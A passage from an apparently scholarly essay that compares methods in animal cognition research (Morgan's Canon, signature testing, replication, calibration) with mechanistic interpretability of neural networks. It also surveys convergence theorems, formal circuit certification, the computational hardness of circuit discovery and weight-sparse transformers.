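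Another approach is to look for an intervening variable, a single internal state that connects many cues to many behaviours. Suppose four cues each affect three behaviours. Separate rules need 4 × 3 = 12 links, but only 4 + 3 = 7 are needed if every cue feeds into one state, such as "my rival can see the food", that controls all three behaviours. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner describe this idea, which comes from Andrew Whiten, as the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept. Animal researchers must infer the state from behaviour, whereas researchers studying a network could change the supposed state directly and check whether all three behaviours change with it.

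### Morgan's Canon and the preference for small circuits

When experiments can't distinguish between two explanations, many animal researchers turn to Morgan's Canon, a principle from the 1890s that behaviour should not be explained by a higher psychological process if a lower one would do. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* quotes Morgan's definition of lower processes as those lower "in the scale of psychological evolution and development".

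People often read the Canon as a preference for simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* collects several objections to the Canon when it is read this way. It is often unclear which process is lower. Simplicity can also favour either the higher or the lower process, since one theory of mind may be simpler than dozens of behaviour rules. And if researchers choose associative learning whenever the evidence is unclear, it will seem more widespread than it is, which will then seem to justify choosing it again.

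Morgan himself rejected simplicity as a criterion. He thought that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and should therefore be rarer. If so, a lower process is more likely than a higher one before anyone runs an experiment. The Canon then rests on a claim about animals that evidence could overturn, and not just on convenience.

Researchers have weaker grounds for preferring small circuits. A size limit stops them from offering the whole network as the explanation, and small circuits are easier to understand. But neither reason makes the smaller of two circuits more likely to be the one the network uses.

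A similar argument to Morgan's for neural networks would need evidence that training tends to produce compact mechanisms. Toy networks trained on several tasks had fewer explanations, which is some evidence for this. But GPT-2's backup heads show that training can also leave more parts than the task needs. Preferring simplicity is better justified when choosing an alignment map, because a very flexible map can itself do the computation it is supposed to find in the network.

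### Testing errors as well as success

In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) say the difficulty arises because several cognitive processes can produce any given behaviour. They recommend testing for signatures, which are characteristic patterns of errors, limits and biases, as well as for success.

Suppose a baboon reliably chooses two peanuts over one. It might track each peanut in working memory, which holds only three or four items. Or it might estimate the two amounts roughly, in which case the choice gets harder as the smaller amount approaches the larger. Success with one and two peanuts fits both accounts, but other choices separate them:

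| Choice | Smaller ÷ larger | If it tracks items | If it estimates amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0.33 | succeeds | easy |
| 2 or 3 | 0.67 | succeeds | harder |
| 3 or 8 | 0.38 | fails | easy |
| 7 or 8 | 0.88 | fails | very hard |

*Inherently Analog Quantity Representations in Olive Baboons (Papio anubis)* (Barnard, Hughes and colleagues, 2013) tested eight baboons that had never taken part in an experiment. An experimenter put up to eight peanut halves in each of two cups, and the baboon got whatever was in the cup it chose. On their first attempts, the baboons chose the larger amount more often than chance when one amount was below five and the other above four, which should be impossible under the tracking account. Their accuracy fell from about 75% on the easiest ratios to 55% on the hardest.

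When both amounts were above four, the group did not clearly beat chance (p = .19). Both accounts can explain this, because all those ratios are hard. Two baboons that completed many more trials chose correctly 65% and 60% of the time on such pairs, which favours estimation. But when the experimenter presented the peanuts one at a time, both baboons tended to choose whichever large amount came second, and one did so in 43 of 45 trials. Neither account predicts that bias, and Barnard and colleagues suspected lapses of attention. The results are good evidence against tracking alone, but they don't show that the baboons estimated number, since more peanuts also meant more food.

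Unbalanced training can also produce a signature. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) taught three macaques the order of seven items, A to G, by rewarding them for choosing the earlier item in each pair. The first 40 trials all paired F with G, so the monkeys were often rewarded for choosing F. If they had learned only how often each item was rewarded, they should have preferred F to items they had never seen. Instead, they chose F less than half the time on the first trial that paired it with a new item, and they went on to learn the order.

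This counts against simple associative accounts, but each monkey completed between 20 and 76 sessions with the same structure and new items, so it could have learned that F would lose to newly added items. Human participants, who had only one session, initially chose F about 80% of the time.

Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, doubts that signature testing can overcome the strongest form of the problem, and argues that some earlier studies had already used it to narrow down the explanations. The doubt seems justified, because two processes could produce the same errors on every test tried so far. A signature is most useful when researchers can name the rival explanations it would rule out.

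### What a formal model adds

Researchers can look for a signature only if each account makes definite predictions. Colin Allen has argued that the concepts behind most work on animal cognition are too informal to support rigorous science in the long run. Voudouris and colleagues also argue for formal models, which can lead to new hypotheses and testable predictions.

One of their examples is a study in which Baum and colleagues compared learning algorithms with cockatoos. To open a puzzle box, a cockatoo had to remove a disc, then a bar, then open the door. The researchers gave each algorithm the same inputs and actions as the bird and compared how they learned. This comparison narrowed down the plausible explanations more precisely than behavioural experiments alone. But the study also reduced removing the disc, which requires the bird to coordinate its beak and claws, to a single yes-or-no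 variable.

A model that fits well may still describe the wrong process. Carrie Figdor has argued that if one model fits the decisions of both humans and fruit flies, this is strong evidence that they share a process. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, gives a counterexample involving choices between two options. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary, which triggers a decision. In a Bayesian model, the decision-maker predicts what it should perceive under each option, compares this with noisy input and updates the probability of each option. With suitable settings, the two models predict the same choices and the same distribution of reaction times. A good fit therefore can't show which process humans use or whether flies share it.

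When data contain random error, an overly complex model can fit them better than the model that produced them, so choosing the model with the best fit can mean choosing the wrong one. Gamboa therefore wants evidence beyond fit, including evidence about the underlying mechanism. Neural network researchers can get such evidence by intervening on internal activations.

### Why failed replications are hard to interpret

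In a survey of 210 animal cognition researchers, about 90% agreed that replications are important, and 79% disagreed that the field does enough of them. But Boyle (2021), in *Replication, Uncertainty and Progress in Comparative Cognition*, argues that neither a successful replication nor a failed one has a clear meaning.

If one group of chimpanzees passes a test and another fails it, one of the results could be a mistake. But both could be right if, for example, only the first group grew up among humans and this helped them develop the ability. The second experiment would then not be a true replication, because a relevant condition had changed. To tell whether it was one, researchers would need to know how the ability develops, which is often an open question. *Bringing big team science to comparative cognition* (2025) likewise warns that different results at different sites may reflect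 real differences between populations.

A successful replication can repeat the original mistake. If an experiment can't distinguish an animal that understands sight from one that follows a rule about where others face, an exact copy can't either. Boyle compares this with a 2011 experiment in which neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. The result replicated, but physicists rightly looked for an error and found one. In psychology, Maes and colleagues failed 15 times to reproduce blocking, a well-known effect in learning, and still had no doubt that it exists. In both cases, well-established theory helped researchers interpret the results, and comparative cognition often lacks such theory.

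Network researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity. If two groups make the same intervention on the same weights and inputs and get clearly different results, at least one has made an error. The ambiguity returns with a second network, which may have learned a different mechanism, but researchers can inspect its weights, as Wu and colleagues did with the permutation networks that did not fit their account.

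### Progress without a known endpoint

Boyle adopts Kristin Andrews's view that comparative cognition progresses by calibration. Researchers use a theory of an ability to judge whether an animal has it, then adjust the theory, the judgement or both in light of the results.

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history of thermometers, the philosopher Hasok Chang described a similar process he called epistemic iteration, in which each stage builds on imperfect knowledge and can revise it. People first relied on their sense of hot and cold to decide that certain instruments responded to temperature. The instruments then became reliable enough that people could use them to correct the sensations that had justified trusting them.

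Mathematical iteration differs from epistemic iteration because its target is well defined. To find √2, we can start with x = 1 and repeatedly replace x with (x + 2/x)/2, which gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. We can prove that the sequence approaches √2, and we can check how close each result is by squaring it. In epistemic iteration, nobody has the correct answer to compare with. Researchers can still ask whether their account has become more precise or covers more cases, and whether they have corrected its assumptions.

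The work on Othello meets this standard because colour labels revealed a representation, and studying that representation led to the better labels "mine" and "theirs". This was progress, though it didn't guarantee that the new description would be the last.

### What each field could borrow

Some network researchers already use signatures without calling them that. Zhong and colleagues, for example, found that a network failed on the pairs of numbers that the pizza algorithm handles badly. Before running their experiments, other researchers could list the errors each candidate algorithm should make. Such errors are especially useful evidence because they come from the intact network and don't depend on the choice of ablation.

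Animal researchers have also long dealt with misleading tests. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recall that dogs once seemed unable to track hidden objects, until later research showed that the test container distracted them. Language models can likewise seem unable to add large numbers partly because of how they split digits into tokens. A researcher who concluded that such a model can't do arithmetic would look for the wrong mechanism.

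The opposite mistake is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unconscious cues. To rule out such cues, Barnard and colleagues ran a control in which two experimenters each filled one cup without knowing how much was in the other. Similarly, one network researcher could write down what each hypothesis predicts, and another could judge the results without knowing which hypothesis is which.

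Animal researchers lack the main advantages of working with networks. They can't copy a jay just before it makes a choice and rerun that moment with one memory changed, or raise the same bird twice with different experiences of theft. They also can't build a real animal with a known mechanism to check their methods, so simulated birds are the nearest substitute. Network researchers could use planted circuits as Brea and colleagues used simulated birds, to check whether a test can distinguish two explanations before relying on it in a language model.

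## Conditions under which convergence can be proved

The procedure for finding √2 comes with a proof that it approaches the right answer. The cycle of hypothesis and experiment can have one too, if three conditions hold:

- the correct account is among the candidates
- for every rival, some available test gives a result that the rival gets wrong and the correct account gets right
- researchers eventually run those tests

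Convergence can be proved if the list of candidate explanations is finite and includes the correct one, and if each test rules out at least one remaining wrong candidate and never the correct one. With *k* candidates, *k* − 1 such tests are always enough to leave only the correct explanation.

Research on networks has often failed to meet one of the conditions. The first probes of Othello-GPT could not show that it tracks "mine" and "theirs", because nobody had proposed those labels yet. In the XOR network with neurons u and v, swapping activations distinguished the two interpretations of u, which no number of ordinary runs could do. For the name-completion circuit, the completeness test covered only a sample of the possible sets of heads.

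### Settling on the truth without knowing it

In the 1960s, E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can achieve when there are infinitely many candidates. Gold's learner receives sentences from an unknown language and guesses the language after each one. It identifies the language in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it stays with the correct one. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

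Suppose a neuron responds either to the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit, or to all positive whole numbers. A researcher sees only numbers that activate it. The researcher could guess that the limit is the largest number seen so far. This works if there is a limit, but otherwise the guess keeps changing forever. The researcher could instead guess "all numbers", but if the limit is 5, nothing the researcher sees will contradict that guess.

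Gold proved that no strategy can always identify a set of numbers from examples if the set may be either all positive whole numbers or only those up to some limit. If a strategy works whenever there is a limit, we can show it the number 1 repeatedly until it guesses a limit of 1, then add 2 until it guesses a limit of 2, and so on. The full sequence contains every number, so the correct answer is "all numbers", but the strategy never stops changing its guess.

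The problem disappears if the researcher also sees numbers that fail to activate the neuron. The researcher can guess "all numbers" until one fails, then guess that the limit is just below the smallest failure so far. If the limit is 5 and 9 fails before 6 does, the guess changes from "all numbers" to 8 and then to 5. Researchers lose this advantage when they describe a real neuron only from text that activates it.

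Even then, a researcher who correctly guesses "all numbers" can never be sure that the next number won't fail. *Means-Ends Epistemology*, a paper on the mathematical theory that grew out of such results, accepts this kind of success, in which a researcher settles on the truth but may never be certain of it. Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) traces the idea to the philosopher C. S. Peirce. In this tradition, a good method of inference would reach the truth across a range of possible situations. By that standard, a circuit search needs to find the right circuit in many networks with different mechanisms, and a high score on one network is not enough.

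### Bayesian convergence

Real test results are often noisy, so a single one may not eliminate a hypothesis. Bayesian reasoning instead gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it with every result:

new odds of H₁ against H₂ = old odds × P(result | H₁) / P(result | H₂).

Suppose H₁ predicts that ablating a head will change the model's answer on 80% of prompts, and H₂ predicts 50%. If the answer changes on 40 of 50 prompts, the odds shift towards H₁ by a factor of 1.6⁴⁰ × 0.4¹⁰, or about 15,000. Someone who started 100 to 1 against H₁ would now be about 150 to 1 in favour of it. As the number of prompts grows, the probability of a false rival like H₂ approaches zero.

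A third hypothesis, H₃, describes a different mechanism from H₁ but also predicts 80%. Every result multiplies the odds between H₁ and H₃ by 1, so even a million more prompts would not change those odds. The data can concentrate belief on these two hypotheses, but any preference between them has to come from elsewhere, such as a prior that favors simple explanations. Likewise, the tests in use cannot distinguish between the XOR explanations that passed all of them.

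The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to start with a probability above zero. This is a problem for the cycle because researchers often think of the best hypothesis only after seeing some results. Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed a Bayesian method for adding hypotheses along the way. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, showed that this way of adding them loses the usual guarantee of convergence on the truth, and offered another that keeps a version of it.

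Shared evidence does not always produce agreement, either. A classic theorem shows that Bayesian reasoners will eventually agree if their initial opinions are compatible, which roughly means that neither rules out something the other considers possible. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, shows that without this condition, even ideally rational people with an endless stream of shared evidence can come to disagree more.

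### How many interventions reveal a causal graph

Some theorems also establish how many experiments convergence takes. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) considered a set of variables whose causal connections are unknown, such as the activity of different genes. An experimenter can randomise any of the variables, which cuts them off from their usual causes.

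Randomising only X shows whether X directly affects another variable Y, once the experimenter allows for the remaining variables, but it hides any effect of Y on X. Leaving both as they are shows whether they are connected, but not always in which direction. Randomising both shows nothing about the pair. To be sure whether either one directly affects the other, the experimenter needs one experiment that randomises only one of them, and a second that randomises either only the other or neither.

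A single experiment can do this for many pairs at once. With eight variables, numbered 0 to 7, four experiments are enough:

| Experiment | Variables randomised |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | none |

For every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one and not the other. Experiments 1 to 3 can't show what affects variable 7 because they all randomise it, so experiment 4 leaves it unrandomised.

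For N variables, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough, and in the worst case they are all necessary. Randomising one variable at a time can take N − 1 experiments, even if the experimenter chooses each one based on earlier results. For 144 variables, the number of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, that means 8 experiments compared with 143. If the experimenter can randomise only eight of 64 variables at once, the worst case is 19 experiments, compared with 7 without the limit and 63 when randomising one at a time.

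Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, feedback loops or biased samples, and that the experimenter learns exactly which variables are statistically independent. They also assume that influences never cancel out. A neural network's components can violate this assumption, for example when one adds x to the output and another subtracts it.

The theorems don't settle whether these experiments find a neural network's true mechanism, because they are about recovering the causal graph, and anyone with the weights can already see which neurons feed into which. In the XOR network, both inputs feed u and v, which feed the output, but this graph is equally consistent with u computing OR and with u computing AND. The theorems do suggest that intervening on many components at once can be much more informative than ablating them one at a time.

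### Certifying a circuit for every input in a region

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness on a sample of inputs, which can miss failures on other inputs. Many neurons apply the function ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network computes x + 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) and a circuit keeps only x. Their outputs match exactly at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 but differ by 1 at x = 1.

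Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verification software to rule out such failures. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. The verifier calculates how far apart the two outputs could be anywhere in a region, dividing the problem into smaller cases if its first estimate is too loose. It either proves that the gap stays within a tolerance δ, finds that it doesn't, or runs out of time.

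The certified properties are input robustness and patching robustness. Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's for every input in a given region when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. Patching robustness keeps the input fixed and lets the parts outside the circuit take any activations they could have on inputs in the region, so it covers every possible resample ablation from that region.

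The method finds a circuit by removing components one at a time, much as ACDC removes connections, but it removes a component only if the certificate still holds without it. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using ordinary checks on three images at a time. The components were single neurons in the handwritten-digit network and filters, which scan an image for a pattern, in the other networks.

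| Network's task | Components | Size of circuit, ordinary search | Those circuits that were input-robust | Size of circuit, certified search | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
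| Guiding an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger, and all of them were input-robust. The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation were also patching-robust in only 33% to 63% of cases.

However, each certified region covered only small changes to three images, and no pixel value in the digit images could change by more than 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised that limit to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is nearly the whole network and therefore explains very little. The compact proofs for permutation networks covered every input, but they needed a detailed explanation first. Verification also remains difficult for transformers, and none of the four networks was a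 transformer.

### When removing one part at a time gets stuck

Certifying a circuit does not show that it is as small as it could be. Hadad and colleagues give a counterexample that is simple enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1.

We call the three terms p, q and r, so that f = p − q + r. On this range, each term equals x, and so does f. Removing a term means setting it to zero.

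| Terms kept | Output | Matches f? |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | x | yes |
| q, r | 0 | no |
| p, r | 2x | no |
| p, q | 0 | no |
| p | x | yes |
| q | −x | no |
| r | x | yes |

Removing any one term changes the output, so a search that removes one term at a time keeps all three. Repeating the search would only test the same three removals again. Hadad and colleagues point out that r alone would have been enough, but so would p alone. These two minimal circuits share only the output neuron that adds the terms.

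Comparing outputs can distinguish the two circuits only on inputs outside the original range. At x = −1, for example, the network and r both give −1, while p gives 0.

The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a working circuit. For example, p works alone, but p and r together give 2x. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if adding components never makes a passing circuit fail, and prove that a one-at-a-time search then always ends with a minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller one that passed, it would have at least one component that the smaller circuit lacks. When the search tried removing that component, the remaining ones would still have included the smaller circuit and passed the test, so the search would have removed it.

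They also give three conditions that together make a test monotonic. The test must certify both kinds of robustness, and the region for patching must include the region for inputs. It must also be possible for any value one component takes on one input to occur together with any value another component takes on a different input. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this third condition exactly, because neurons that depend on the same input vary together. In the example, p, q and r are always equal, so p = 0.2 never occurs with q = 0.7.

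We could still use a stricter ablation, which replaces each missing term with its value on a different input. Keeping only p would then give x − z + z′, which usually isn't x. Keeping only r, or any two terms, fails in the same way. The stricter ablation therefore reduces the two answers to one, the circuit with all three terms.

### A minimal circuit may not be the only one

Even a monotonic test with independent replacements can leave several minimal circuits. Suppose a, b and c each copy x, and the output is their median. Any two copies are enough to output x, whatever value the third takes, but one copy is not. Adding a component never breaks a working circuit, so the search always ends with a minimal one. This can be {a, b}, {a, c} or {b, c}, depending on which component the search removes first.

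Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help here either, since all three have two parts. It can also be hard to tell whether a circuit is the smallest. Hadad and colleagues approach this problem using blocking sets, which are groups of components that share at least one member with every working circuit. In the median network, any two copies form a blocking set, because removing both leaves only one. If the test is monotonic, the smallest group that includes a member of every blocking set is a smallest possible circuit.

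A large network has too many blocking sets to list, but even a partial list gives a lower bound on circuit size. In tests on digits, the researchers checked sets of up to three neurons. Some of the circuits found by the one-at-a-time search matched this bound, so no smaller circuit could have passed.

### How hard it is to search for circuits

Trying every circuit quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. The 31 neurons in the digit network have about 2 billion subsets, and the 72 filters in the photograph network have about 5 × 10²¹. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether a more efficient search could avoid this growth in multilayer perceptrons.

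Many versions of the circuit-finding problem probably can't be solved efficiently. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on just one input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input puts the problem in a class they believe is harder still. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable.

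A weaker goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is feasible. Such a circuit works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, but its other neurons may be unnecessary. To find one for a single input in a network of 1,024 neurons, we can order the neurons and remove the first 512. If the output stays the same, we try removing the first 768, and otherwise only the first 256. After ten such checks, we know a point where removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that searches such as ACDC sometimes give useful results because they are well suited to this easier problem. This would also explain why the circuits these searches find often contain unnecessary parts.

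Checking every subset of a small group of neurons, as Yavuz did, is also feasible however large the rest of the network is. Adolfi and colleagues left open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit when its size doesn't matter.

These results are about the worst case. Trained networks could have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. Researchers can also try to train networks to have such structure.

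### Training networks to have simpler circuits

InterpBench trains a network around a circuit chosen in advance. A less restrictive approach lets the network learn its own circuits but forces them to be simple. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

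They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below 0.15 when every other part was held at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Ablating them from the full model severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

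The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Early in the network, one signal indicates an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

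A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model closes two if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. With 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model closes only one.

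Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also put an extra opening bracket in a comment before a flat list, which made the model close the list with two brackets. Long lists caused the same failure in ordinary models of similar ability. These results are stronger evidence for the account than a good faithfulness score, because the search for the circuit had not used these examples.

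These results don't prove that each circuit is the only one that would pass. Sparse training had not removed all duplication, since the researchers merged parts that seemed redundant in a few cases. They also acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly interpretable.

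A bigger obstacle is that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach to reach the most advanced models. They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, and an edit that works in both models doesn't show that they normally compute the answer in the same way.

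*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. One advantage of explaining weights is that they stay the same for every input. But a weight can play different roles in several circuits, so explaining it on one set of inputs may not be enough.

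### Conditions and guarantees

| Condition | What it guarantees | Where researchers have met it |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list includes the correct account, and reliable tests separate it from every rival | The correct account is the only one left | The two readings of u and v in the small XOR network, if one of them is correct |
| The learner sees both what belongs and what doesn't, in a suitable infinite family of candidates | Finitely many wrong guesses, then the correct one, perhaps without certainty | Gold's model of language learning |
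| The true hypothesis starts with some probability, and the data keep separating it from its rivals | Belief concentrates on the truth, or on a group that makes the same predictions | Idealised statistical problems |
| No hidden common causes, feedback, biased samples or cancelling influences, and exact knowledge of which variables are independent | The full causal graph after at most log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down | Idealised causal systems; a neural network's graph is already known |
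| The system is small enough to test every candidate | A complete list of the explanations that pass | XOR networks, and groups of 12 neurons in language models |
| An explanation is precise enough for a compact proof | A minimum accuracy for the network, but not a unique explanation | 45 of 100 permutation networks, with a bound of at least 95% |
| A verifier can check the whole region | A circuit that stays close to the network's output on every input there | Image networks with 8 to 72 components, near a few images |
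| Adding parts never breaks a working circuit | One-at-a-time removal ends with a minimal circuit, possibly one of several | Simple examples such as the median network; the known sufficient conditions rarely hold exactly in ordinary networks |
| Training plants a known circuit | A reference for checking other methods | The small networks in InterpBench |
| Training forces most weights to zero | No formal guarantee, but much smaller circuits in practice | Small transformers trained on Python code |
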